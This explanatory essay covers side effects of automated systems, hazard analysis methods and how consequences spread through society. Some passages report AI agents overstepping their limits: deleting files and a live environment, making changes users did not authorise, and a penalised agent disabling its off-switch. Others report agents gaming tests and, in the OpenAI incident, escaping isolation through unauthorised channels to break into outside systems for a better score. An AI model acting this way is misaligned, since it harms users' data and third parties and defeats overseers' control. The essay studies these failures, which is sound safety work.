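Here R is the original reward, n is the number of other goals, and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could expect for goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible, with later rewards counting for less. The penalty is the average size of the change in the agent's ability to reach the other goals, compared with doing nothing. The designer sets the penalty's strength, λ.

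To apply this to the robot, treat each route as a single action and give it three other goals with invented values:

| Other goal | Do nothing | Go through the vase | Go around the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put flowers in the vase | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Keep the floor dry | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Reach the window | 6 | 8 | 8 |

Going through the vase changes the three values by 10, 3 and 2, an average of 5. Going around changes them by 1, 0 and 2, an average of 1. If λ is 0.01, the adjusted rewards are

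- through the vase: 0.90 − 0.01 × 5 = 0.85
- around the vase: 0.88 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.87

so the robot goes around. It would still break the vase if λ were below 0.005. If λ were above 0.88, both routes would score less than zero and the robot would stay where it was.

Both routes make the window easier to reach, and AUP penalises this improvement as well. Turner and colleagues counted gains to discourage agents from resisting shutdown. If a person is about to switch the robot off, doing nothing leaves it unable to pursue any goal, so avoiding shutdown increases its ability to pursue all of them. In their experiments, an agent penalised only for losses disabled its off-switch, while an agent that was penalised for both gains and losses and could plan several steps ahead left the switch alone.

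The other goals need not resemble what the designer wants. In one small grid world, five randomly generated goals were enough. The 2020 experiments used a single extra goal in SafeLife, a much larger game that rewards agents for building or removing patterns of cells but not for leaving the green ones alone. In levels where patterns kept appearing on their own, the AUP agent had 39 percent of the side effects of an ordinary agent and 111 percent of the reward.

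Other levels gave weaker results. In static levels with more green cells, the AUP agent caused 63 percent of the ordinary agent's side effects and earned less reward. In a task that involved removing red cells, it prevented only about a quarter of the side effects, far fewer than a simple penalty on any change did. But an agent with that penalty usually earned no reward when its surroundings changed by themselves, as most real surroundings do. Turner and colleagues also found that side effects tended to increase when the AUP agent trained on more varied levels, though it still caused fewer than the ordinary agent.

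### What counts as doing nothing

AUP compares each action with a situation called the baseline, and the choice of baseline can give an agent strange incentives. Suppose a robot earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. If the baseline is a world in which the robot never acted, the vase breaks in that world, so the robot receives a penalty for as long as the real vase is whole. In the 2019 experiments, agents with this baseline rescued the vase, collected the reward and put it back on the belt.

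Turner and colleagues kept a robot from putting a vase back on a conveyor belt after removing it by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing keeps it safe, so the robot has no reason to return it.

In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out that undoing an effect is sometimes right. A robot on its way to the shops opens the front door, and the wind may blow in and knock over a vase. If the robot looks ahead, it receives the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, and shutting the door behind it doesn't reduce that penalty. Shutting the door removes a by-product of the task, whereas putting a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt defeats the task's purpose. Neither baseline distinguishes between these two ways of undoing an effect.

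Doing nothing is also a poor standard of safety for a car on a highway, or for an agent in charge of a disk that is filling up. Where tiny actions have large, unpredictable effects, the penalty may stop the agent from acting at all. Lowering λ would let it act, but might also allow serious side effects. Lindner and colleagues conclude that the designer still has to say which effects people value, which is much of the work the penalty was supposed to save.

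*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the method to scores other than Q and adjusts λ while the agent runs, which gives a guarantee about the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

### How often language-model agents exceed a request

A language-model agent usually follows instructions in ordinary language and can issue a huge variety of commands. Recent tests of such agents therefore compare what an agent changed with what the user had permitted, rather than calculating a penalty for each action.

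*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a test of 11 language models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Some requests were ambiguous, such as one to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email when there were two. The models had instructions to ask when a request was unclear, but they made a change without asking in 38.8 percent of runs on these tasks. In 8.4 percent of runs on the clear tasks, they made an unauthorised change, such as commenting on an internal ticket when the user had only asked for a reply to a customer.

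Overall, 15.2 percent of runs had violations, and the rate varied from 5.5 to 25.9 percent between models. Ambiguous requests made up 22 percent of the tasks but about 57 percent of the runs with violations. Violations were also about twice as common when the target record was linked to others (a meeting in a series, for instance) as when it stood alone. When three of the models had to follow a confirmation policy, violations fell by 52 to 71 percent, but the share of tasks they completed fell by 13 to 17 percentage points.

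Agents that write and run code can do more permanent damage. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, describe a request to tidy a folder that contained some rubbish, some project files and the only copy of the passwords for a live system. One agent deleted everything. The study covered 500 such scenarios, without a separate permission check on each action. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent went beyond the request, for three language models that the researchers ran in four products:

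| Product | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |

The model Sonnet 4.6 went beyond the request about 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands, which stops to ask whether it should continue. OpenHands completed slightly more of the tasks than the other products, so its low rates weren't the result of doing less work.

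These rates are probably somewhat too high. A person re-examined 50 runs and found that about a quarter of the ones the scoring software had flagged were harmless. All these false alarms came from one type of scenario.

Qu and colleagues also tested whether stating what the agent may touch helps. In 76 paired scenarios, removing this statement raised one model's rate from zero to 17.1 percent. But the effect for that model shrank to 2.6 percentage points when they also varied other features of the scenarios. Stating the limits seems worthwhile but is unlikely to eliminate the problem.

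Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) report much higher rates in *VeriHarm-Bench*. Four models completed 95.1 percent of the coding tasks but caused a specific harm while doing so in 58.2 percent of all runs. In one task, the agent had to add the contents of one file to another with a script that was safe to run more than once. It met this condition by emptying the first file, so there was nothing left to add a second time.

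This failure rate does not reflect everyday use, because Chen and colleagues looked for tasks that cause harm. They started with 200 ordinary tasks and had language models reword the instructions, up to five times each, until an agent succeeded and did damage. They then kept the 150 best examples. However, the four models in the final test had played no part in this search and were stronger than the ones that had. A tester who checked only for the requested result would have passed every successful run, although about 61 percent of them also caused harm.

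### Amazon's Kiro agent

In December 2025, engineers at AWS let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes to a live system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a customer-facing system was interrupted for 13 hours, according to a Financial Times report cited by The Standard. The Decoder says the Financial Times relied on four people familiar with the matter.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event was brief and affected only Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers their spending, in one of its 39 regions. No customers contacted Amazon about it. The company still began requiring a second person to review access to live systems.

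The two sides also give different accounts of a second incident. The Financial Times reported at least two incidents, and Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". But *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, apparently a repost of the newspaper's article, quotes Amazon as referring to "both instances" and says that the second did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. Amazon may therefore be denying only that the second incident affected AWS, not that it happened.

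The explanations of the December event are easier to reconcile. Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, a summary of the press reports, says that Kiro normally needs approval from two people but had the permissions of the engineer using it, which were broader than expected. These permissions explain how Kiro could delete the environment, but not why it did.

Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand, and an engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the environment. But an ordinary script would have deleted it only if somebody had written that command, and an engineer might have realised that customers were using the system. Amazon has not published its internal account, so outsiders can't tell what Kiro's instructions were or whether a less destructive fix was available.

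### The intrusion into Hugging Face

A far more serious incident happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The agents escaped from their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model running with reduced safeguards. The agents communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure and gained internet access. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), reached other outside organisations.

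OpenAI asked two independent research firms, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the agents' behaviour. METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

Accounts of the agents' aim differ slightly. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test, while METR thought they were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored. In either case, the intrusion was a way to get a better score, whereas the robot in the 2016 example gained nothing from breaking the vase, which was simply in its path. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's own report told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

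The agents' escape can be seen as the first-order consequence of the test, the intrusion as the second-order consequence, and Hugging Face's work to shut them out as the third. OpenAI discovered its part late. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials, it learned that they had already been revoked. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July.

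CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before the intrusion, and Axios says that the company missed several warnings or failed to act on them. The outside analysis by METR and Redwood can't settle why, because OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026).

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. If so, the company already had a suitable control but wasn't using it in the test. Its planned changes include tighter network access, monitoring of the models' written reasoning and a more centralised response to incidents. It will also change how it trains its models, because it considers the incident a failure of alignment (making a model's behaviour match what its developers intend) as much as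 of security.

### What a script could have done

One way to separate an agent's contribution from everything else is to imagine an ordinary script in its place, with the same permissions and surroundings:

| Failure | What a script could share | What depended on the agent's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a password backup | No check before deletion | Treating the file as rubbish |
| Forwarding one of two emails | An unclear request | Guessing instead of asking |
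| Kiro | Excessive permissions and no second review | Deleting the environment as a repair |
| Hugging Face | Weak isolation and missed warnings | Breaking into other systems for a better score |

The problems in the middle column are familiar. Knight's staff also missed warnings, and Cloudflare's clean-up task also acted on an unclear request. Designers can address many of these problems without knowing how an agent makes its choices, especially by limiting its permissions.

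The last column calls for more caution because an agent that meets an obstacle may look for a way around it. By contrast, a script that reaches a locked folder usually stops with an error or tries the same thing again. Similarly, Power Peg could not have searched for another route into the market if an exchange had refused Knight's orders.

This changes how strong a control has to be. Suppose a barrier gives way to one attempt in a thousand. It will almost certainly stop a script that runs into it once by accident. But if 1,200 agents each make one independent attempt, the chance that at least one gets through is

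1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70.

If the agents can also exchange messages, the one that succeeds can tell the others how.

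## Hazard analysis of technical systems

Engineers traced most of the failures described so far after the outcome was known. Hazard analysis is a systematic search for hazards and their causes, normally before a system goes into use. A hazard is a system state that can lead to a loss under some conditions in the system's environment. For example, a nearly full disk is a hazard even while the server runs normally, because a burst of new data could fill the disk and stop the server.

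*Model-based Hazard and Impact Analysis* (Dobi, Gleirscher and colleagues, 2015) sorts the main methods by direction. Some work forward from a fault to its effects, and others work back from a hazard to its causes. The log-deletion script is a convenient test for these methods because we already know its chain of consequences. The script deletes old files, the billing job fails without them, and the job's error messages fill the disk again.

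### From a broken part to its effects

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works forward. The analyst divides the system into parts, lists the ways in which each part can fail (its failure modes), and writes down the causes and effects of each. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, describe a further step, in which the analyst rates every failure mode and calculates a risk priority number:

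RPN = severity × occurrence × detection.

Each rating usually runs from 1 to 10. A 10 means the worst harm, the most frequent failure or the failure that is hardest to detect. Two rows for the script might look like this:

| Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script deletes files outside the log folder | Customer records disappear | 9 | 2 | 3 | 54 |
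| Script does not start after a reboot | Someone has to clear the disk by hand | 3 | 6 | 3 | 54 |

The two problems have equal scores but may not deserve equal attention, because the ratings are only ranks. A severity of 9 is worse than a severity of 3, but not necessarily three times as bad. Suppose losing the records costs $1 million and happens once in ten years, while the failed start costs $100 of staff time and happens once a month. Losing the records then costs an average of $100,000 a year, more than eighty times the $1,200 for the failed starts. An analyst can avoid the worst of this problem by dealing with every very severe failure first, whatever its RPN.

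FMEA is good at finding ways the script could break, including an empty variable like the one in Steam's script. It would probably miss the billing failure, because the script is working as intended when it deletes old logs. The problem could appear in a row for the billing job, if the analyst lists "input files missing" as a failure mode and asks what might remove them. But someone checking a clean-up script has little reason to include the billing job in the analysis.

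The method can trace effects beyond the first one. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, apply failure modes to an imaginary AI tool that advises air traffic controllers on landing order. If a controller can't understand the advice, the tool saves her no time. If this keeps happening, she may start to ignore the tool, or follow its advice without understanding it. One failure mode can therefore have two opposite second-order effects, which call for different remedies.

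### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree works back from a loss or hazard to the combinations of events that could cause it. Bell Laboratories developed the method in the early 1960s to analyse the Minuteman missile system. The analyst connects events with OR, where any one of them is enough, and AND, where all of them are necessary. A small tree for the server might read:

- No invoices go out if the billing job does not start OR the job cannot read its log files.
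- The job cannot read the files if their permissions have changed OR the files are gone.
- The files are gone if the disk has reached 90 percent AND the script is on AND the files are old enough to delete.

The analyst then looks for minimal cut sets, the smallest sets of basic events that cause the loss. This tree has three. Two contain a single event each, a failed start in one and a change of permissions in the other. The third contains three events that are all part of normal operation, so a fault tree can describe harm that occurs when no part has failed.

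It can also give a probability. Suppose the script is always on, the disk reaches 90 percent before one in five billing runs, and the files are old enough in half of all runs. The chance of losing the files is then 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 if the two conditions are independent. They may not be, because a rush of orders could fill the disk and also delay billing until its files are old, and the chance could then be as high as 0.2.

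The main weakness of a fault tree is that somebody has to name the loss first. An administrator worried about the disk would put "disk full" at the top, and would reach the billing job only after asking which programs might suddenly write a lot of data. An ordinary fault tree also has no loops, so it can't show that the error messages trigger the script again.

An event tree works forward from a trigger and branches wherever events could go one of two ways, often at a safeguard that could work or fail. Here the trigger is the disk reaching 90 percent full, and the safeguard is the script. Suppose the script frees space 99 percent of the time. An analyst might well stop at the branch where it does, since the safeguard has worked.

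Continuing along it gives a different picture. If the billing job still needs the deleted files in 10 percent of cases, and nobody notices the errors in time in 30 percent of those, the chance that the disk fills by this route is

0.99 × 0.10 × 0.30 ≈ 0.03.

The chance that the disk fills because the script fails is at most 0.01. With these invented figures, at least about three-quarters of full disks would follow a clean-up that worked, because the script so rarely fails.

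### Guide words for each flow

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) examines what passes between the parts. Engineers developed it for chemical plants, where a team considers each pipe in turn and applies a list of guide words, such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse", "late" and "other than". In software, the flows are files, messages and commands:

| Flow | Guide word | What the team might find |
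|---|---|---|
| Disk reading to the script | No | The script never runs, and the disk fills |
| Log files to the billing job | No | The job fails and restarts repeatedly |
| Error messages to the disk | More | The messages use up the free space |
| Delete commands to the disk | Other than | The script deletes a file that someone has just replaced |

HAZOP can find both halves of the log-file chain, and the last row also covers the accountant's lost billing record. But the team can apply guide words only to flows on its diagram, and nobody had recorded that the billing job reads old logs. A diagram based on the design documents would omit that flow, so the team would need to check which programs actually open the files.

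Designers also need to plan a safe response to each deviation they find. Cloudflare's engineers had in effect applied the guide word "more" to their feature file when they limited its size, but they still needed a way to handle an oversized file safely.

### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a four-step method for finding harm that can occur even when every part does what its designers specified. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has been developing it since 2004. Analysts using STPA treat an accident as a failure of control, in which nothing kept the parts within safe limits, whether or not one of them broke.

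The analyst begins with losses, which are outcomes that matter to the people affected, and the hazards that could lead to them. For the server, these might be:

- Loss 1: the company does not get paid.
- Loss 2: the server stops working.
- Hazard 1: a file that somebody still needs is missing (could lead to loss 1).
- Hazard 2: the disk has no free space (could lead to losses 1 and 2).

The analyst reverses a hazard to get a constraint, such as "no file that somebody still needs may be missing". The analyst also sets a boundary around what the designers can control. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) gives the example of a construction company that can put a fence around the roof it is repairing but not around the neighbour's.

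The next step is to draw the control structure, in which each controller sends control actions to a process and receives feedback from it. The administrator controls the script by choosing its settings, and the script controls the disk by deleting files. The disk gauge provides the script's feedback. Each controller has a process model, which is the information about the process that it uses to choose its actions. The script's model consists of how full the disk is and how old each file is.

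*The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Sloss, 2024) lists four conditions for controlling a process, taken from the cybernetics pioneer W. R. Ashby: a goal, a way to act, a model of the process and a way to observe it. The script has a goal and a way to act, but its model and observations leave out what uses the files. An analyst could notice this gap without knowing that a billing job exists.

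In the third step, the analyst considers four ways in which each control action could be unsafe. For "delete old files", they might be:

| How the action is unsafe | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The disk reaches 90 percent and the script deletes nothing | 2 |
| Provided | The script deletes files that somebody still needs | 1 |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The script deletes the month's logs an hour before the monthly billing run | 1 |
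| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The script continues deleting after it has freed enough space | 1 |

The second row describes harm that occurs without any part failing. The disk gauge is accurate, the script follows its instructions, and the disk carries out the command. Analysts using FMEA ask how the script could fail, whereas this row comes from asking when a successful deletion would do harm.

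The last step is to look for scenarios that could cause each unsafe action, or could lead to the hazard some other way. Falzone and Sloss use four types, which fit the server as follows:

- The controller's behaviour is wrong. The script's rule treats every old file as unnecessary.
- The feedback is wrong or missing. The gauge reports free space but nothing about which programs need the files.
- The action does not reach the process. The script issues a delete command without permission to remove the files.
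- The process behaves unexpectedly. On Unix systems, deleting a file that a program still has open frees no space until the program closes it.

The first two scenarios explain the missing billing files, and the other two could leave the disk full. Together they suggest changes to the design, such as recording which programs use each folder and checking that record before a deletion.

STPA produces the requirement that the script must not delete a file somebody still needs, which gives the administrator a good reason to find out who needs the files. It doesn't reveal that the billing job reads old logs, so an administrator who writes "nobody" beside the requirement without checking will miss the problem as easily as one using FMEA.

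The method also produces a lot of paperwork. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, calculate that a small system with 20 control actions can have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios. That is 16 scenarios per control action, so doubling the actions doubles the work, which is slower than the exponential growth they warn of. Even so, at ten minutes each, 320 scenarios would take over 53 hours.

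### Google's shrinking quotas

Google sets a quota on the computing resources that each of its internal services may use. A program called a quota rightsizer monitors the services and automatically reduces the quota of any that consistently uses less than it is allowed. In STPA terms, reducing a quota is a control action, and it is unsafe if the new quota is smaller than the service needs.

According to Falzone and Sloss, engineers had paid close attention to how the rightsizer calculated new quotas but understood the feedback less well. The figure for current use came from combining the results of several data collectors through complicated steps. If that figure was too low, the rightsizer would work as designed and cut the quota to match.

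In 2021, an automated system scheduled a cut to a critical service's quota. It delayed the cut for several weeks so that somebody could intervene, but it never notified anyone that the cut was pending. The cut then took effect and caused a significant outage. The smaller quota was the first-order consequence, the service's lack of resources was the second, and the outage was the third.

The delay shows why STPA emphasises hazards as well as failures. The system was in a hazardous state for weeks while every service still worked, so an alarm based on errors that users saw would not have gone off. A message about the pending cut could have prevented the outage. The rightsizer was reliable, so Google's usual remedy of setting a reliability target for it would have done little.

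Falzone and Sloss report that Google has since found hundreds of scenarios in some of its most complex systems and fixed problems before they caused outages, with each analysis taking a matter of engineer-weeks. This is encouraging evidence that the method is practical outside aircraft and power stations. But Falzone and Sloss don't estimate how many of the scenarios would ever have caused harm, how many hazards the analyses missed, or what the same engineers would have found in the same time with another method.

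They also say that most accidents in complex systems come from parts that all work as designed, but they give no count to support this. The loss of data centre demand in Virginia in 2024 fits this claim well, but Knight Capital's losses began with a server that a technician had missed.

### What comparisons of the methods found

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner ran one of the few controlled comparisons. They divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Each group used fault trees, FMEA and STPA once, on three different systems: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The students had two hours of training in each method and two hours to write safety requirements for the software with it. The table gives the averages:

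| Method | Share of requirements | Share of requirement types | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 |
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first column "recall", which normally means the share of all real cases that a method finds, but the three figures here add up to 100 percent, so they appear to be shares of everything the groups reported. They would be the same if all three methods had missed half of the real hazards.

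STPA took significantly longer, which Abdulkhaleq and Wagner count as lower efficiency. But it produced about 10 percent more requirements per minute than FMEA and about 45 percent more than fault trees. The students found the three methods about equally easy to use.

The experiment gives modest support to STPA. It rests on only nine group reports, three for each method, from people with little experience of safety analysis. The scheme for sorting requirements into types also came partly from a book by Leveson, which may have favoured her method. Comparing the methods by how many requirements they produced probably put fault trees at a disadvantage, since each tree examines the causes of a single event. A team that already knows which loss it fears most might still prefer a fault tree.

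Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also cite a 2014 comparison using an aircraft's wheel brakes, in which STPA identified hazards that a standard aviation process had omitted, particularly ones involving software and people. Leveson led that comparison herself. In a stronger test, experienced engineers would spend equal time with each method, and independent judges would decide which hazards were real and important without knowing which method had produced them.

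### Language models as analysts

Much of STPA consists of asking the same few questions about every control action, so researchers have tried using language models for this work. Raeisdanaei and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 scenarios for an aircraft braking system. Reviewers familiar with STPA rated 39 of the unsafe control actions correct and useful, 6 correct but useless, and 5 incorrect. They rated 49 of the scenarios correct and useful.

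The second result looks too favorable. The researchers had given the model some hazards from unrelated examples, and 22 of its 50 scenarios used them. In one, a communication error prevented a satellite from collecting scientific data. Reviewers rated all 22 useful, although this one seems irrelevant to designing aircraft brakes. The brake example also came from a published handbook that may have been in the model's training data. Earlier studies that Raeisdanaei and colleagues cite found that about half of such output, or less, was correct.

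Language models can produce long lists of hazards cheaply. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, used GPT-4o to analyse an app that recommends walking trails. The model took a few minutes and less than two dollars to generate 1,159 hazards from 145 possible losses. The researchers merged these into 50 with the model's help and designed safeguards for three. People still had to choose which hazards mattered, and that work grows with the length of the list.

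*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a much larger test, measured that kind of judgement using 3,000 cases from real car projects, all involving a vehicle that produces drive force when it should not. Under the industry's safety standard, engineers rate how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises, and how easily the people involved could avoid the harm. A fixed table then converts the ratings into a safety level, from "no special requirements" through A, B and C to D, the strictest.

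Nine models, including GPT-5.5, did badly. Wu and colleagues scored them with macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and gives rare levels the same weight as common ones. The best model scored 0.261 out of a possible 1. A few simple rules, based on details such as the difference in speed between two vehicles, scored 0.171 and beat five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. Two engineers reviewed each case and agreed on about 90 percent of their ratings before resolving their differences.

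The models dismissed some real risks, rating 14.9 percent of the cases at levels A to C as needing no special safety requirements. The figure rose to 41.0 percent when they had to write out their reasoning first, although an engineer might reasonably expect this step to make an assessment more careful. The models also exaggerated some risks. In one case, a car was already slowing down 33 metres from a person crossing the road. Experts chose level B, but the model did not account for the driver's chance to react and chose D.

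Wu and colleagues conclude that the models are better suited to exploring hazards than to rating them. Even this may be generous, because the models were nearly perfect at naming the people at risk but scored at most 0.200 out of 1 for describing the right chain of events. They often left out details such as a downhill road, which affects both the danger and the driver's ability to avoid it. All the cases concern one malfunction, so the models might do better or worse on others.

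Software around the model can prevent some omissions. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) describe a tool they built that creates an empty entry for every combination of controller, action and type of unsafe action. The model must fill in each entry or explain why the combination does not apply. However, the model also draws up the list of controllers and actions, so if it leaves out the billing job, the tool will not create an entry for it.

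Tetteh and colleagues also describe faults that an engineer should look for in such output, including citations of safety standards that do not exist and requirements too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe". With models from five companies, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. The length of a list is weak evidence that it includes the important hazard.

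### How much anyone can foresee

Hazard analysts dispute Perrow's claim that some combinations of failures in complex, tightly coupled systems will escape any analysis. Hong and colleagues argue that a problem nobody anticipated may still have been predictable. For example, they say that without a systematic analysis they would not have thought of a trail app recommending a walk in hazardous conditions.

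The two claims are compatible, because analysis could find most dangerous interactions and still miss a few. The disagreement is about how many remain and how harmful they are, which affects what a company should do. The company should spend more on analysis if careful analysis leaves only minor hazards. If it regularly leaves catastrophic ones, more analysis will not make the system acceptable, and the company may have to loosen the connections between the system's parts or not build it.

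Past accidents rarely settle the question, because each side can explain the same event. A hazard analyst can say a better analysis would have found the cause, and Perrow's supporters can answer that there is always another interaction nobody has thought of. Neither reply helps much unless somebody says in advance what a good analysis should find.

Hindsight bias makes this harder, because people who know how something ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was. An analyst who already knows about the billing job will find it with any of the methods above, and will probably credit the method. Google's quota example has the same weakness as evidence. Falzone and Sloss say the dangerous scenario "quickly jumped out" during analysis, but they wrote this knowing about the 2021 outage, and it is unclear whether anyone identified the scenario beforehand.

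A fairer test would give analysts the design documents of real systems as they were before an outage, mixed with documents from systems that ran without trouble, without telling them which were which. Independent judges would check whether each analysis described the actual chain of events specifically enough for an engineer to prevent it. A vague entry such as "The service may become unavailable" should not count. The judges would also need to limit the number of hazards each analysis could list, since a list of 1,159 is likely to contain something that resembles almost any outage. Tests of language models would need unpublished cases, because the models' training data may include accounts of the famous ones.

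If analysts found most of the chains, and found more when given more time, this would support Hong and colleagues. Perrow's view would gain support if several skilled teams missed the same chains and extra time made little difference. Some misses would support neither side. For example, the race condition behind AWS's 2025 outage entered the software after the design stage, though repeating the analysis after each change might have caught it.

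Before anything goes wrong, companies can also have two teams analyse the same system separately and use the overlap between their lists to estimate how many hazards both missed. Suppose one team finds 40 hazards, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards. If it also found half of all the hazards, there are 60 in total. Together the teams found 50, so they missed about 10.

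This calculation assumes that a hazard one team missed is no harder for the other to find. Perrow's argument is about interactions that are hard for everyone to see. Neither list would include them, and they would not affect the overlap, so the company should treat ten as a minimum.

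## Mapping consequences for society

STPA and the other hazard analysis methods need a list of parts, flows or controllers, and nobody has such a list for society. If a benefits agency's software suspends a payment, the effects may pass through a tenant, a landlord and the local housing market, and the agency has no design document for any of them. Methods for these cases instead rely on what people know about one another's behaviour.

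### Drawing a futures wheel

The simplest of these methods is the futures wheel, which Jerome Glenn invented in 1971 as a student at the Antioch Graduate School of Education. It is a structured form of brainstorming that needs only paper and a pen. As Glenn (2021) explains in *The Futures Wheel*, a group writes a trend, event or decision in the middle of the page. The leader asks what would follow from it and writes each answer, a first-order consequence, at the end of a short spoke. The leader then tells the group to forget the centre and asks what would follow from each of these consequences. The answers form a second ring, and repeating the question gives a third.

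Suppose that the centre reads: "Every week, a program compares the earnings claimants report with their employers' payroll records, and suspends the benefit if the figures differ." Part of the wheel might look like this:

| First order | Second order | Third order |
|---|---|---|
| Payments stop within days of a mismatch | Some tenants fall behind with their rent | Landlords avoid tenants who receive benefits |
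| Payments stop within days of a mismatch | Some claimants turn down jobs with irregular hours | Restaurants struggle to fill short shifts |
| The agency catches overpayments early | Fewer claimants build up large debts to the agency | Charities get fewer requests for debt advice |
| Officers no longer review every case | The agency closes some local offices | Claimants ask librarians for help with online forms |
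| Payments depend on employers' records | Some workers ask for cash in hand | The state collects less income tax |

The United Nations Development Programme's guide *Introduction to the Futures Wheel* recommends that groups assume each entry happens and then ask what comes next. It also recommends that they write exactly what changes and for whom, because vague entries lead to even vaguer ones, and that they look for both good and bad effects in every ring of the wheel.

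Entries can contradict each other. Smaller debts to the agency would reduce requests for debt advice, but rent arrears would increase them. Glenn thinks revealing contradictions may be a strength of the method, and this one gives the agency a specific question to ask the charities.

He was less satisfied with the range of entries, because economists, for example, tended to list economic effects. In his second version of the wheel, the group has to consider effects in a fixed set of areas, such as politics, culture and psychology. Programmers who had to consider psychological effects might realise that some claimants would become afraid to open the agency's letters.

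### From 5 entries to 125

If every entry leads to five more, the three rings contain 5, 25 and 125 entries, and a fourth would add 625. Real wheels can come close to these numbers. *The Futures Wheel* (Bengston, 2015), a research note by a social scientist at the US Forest Service, describes a wheel with 5, 26 and 122 entries about northern forests growing uniformly old. Bengston says a broad change may have 20 or more first-order consequences, which at five per step would mean 500 or more entries in the third ring. Groups usually stop at the third ring because later links become too tenuous.

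Some groups filter entries as they draw the wheel. Under the "rule of unanimity", they add an entry only if everyone finds it plausible. This keeps out wild speculation but gives each person a veto. Suppose six people judge independently, and each has a 90 percent chance of recognising a real consequence as plausible. All six will accept it only 53 percent of the time (0.9⁶), so the group will reject nearly half of the real consequences suggested. It may well lose those that only one member, perhaps a former claimant, knows from experience. If the group required only four votes out of six, it would keep 98 percent of the real consequences suggested.

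Bengston prefers to include even remote possibilities and rank them afterwards. In one version of the method, the group scores each consequence for desirability and likelihood. Analysts then look for harmful consequences that are likely, good ones that are unlikely without help, and surprises that could be catastrophic. They also look for consequences that different groups score differently. For example, a landlord and a tenant may disagree about whether it is undesirable for landlords to avoid tenants on benefits.

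In *The Futures Polygon*, Pacinelli also asks a panel to estimate the probability that each consequence will occur by a set date. Under a procedure called Delphi, the panel members see the spread of one another's estimates, give reasons and revise their answers over several rounds. Pacinelli argues that a plausible event need not be probable. If each step on the benefit wheel had a 60 percent chance of following from the one before, a third-order consequence would have a 22 percent chance of occurring by its own path, and only about 27 of the 125 would do so.

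People's probability estimates are often inconsistent. A panel might give a 50 percent chance that claimants avoid irregular jobs, an 80 percent chance that restaurants are short of staff if claimants do, and a 30 percent chance that restaurants are short of staff overall. The first two estimates imply that the third should be at least 40 percent.

### Loops and delays

A branching wheel is poorly suited to showing feedback loops. A group may notice a loop when a late entry repeats an early one. In Glenn's example, new highways attract more drivers, who cause congestion, which leads to more highways. But the wheel doesn't show how strong such a loop is or how long it takes.

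A causal loop diagram consists of variables joined by arrows. A plus sign on an arrow means the effect changes in the same direction as the cause, and a minus sign means it changes in the opposite direction. *Financial toxicity among cancer survivors*, a medical paper that uses these diagrams, explains that a loop with an even number of minus signs, including none, is reinforcing (strengthening), and a loop with an odd number is balancing (weakening). Two short parallel lines mark a delay, according to *System dynamics of preadolescent mental wellbeing*.

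The benefit check might contain these two loops:

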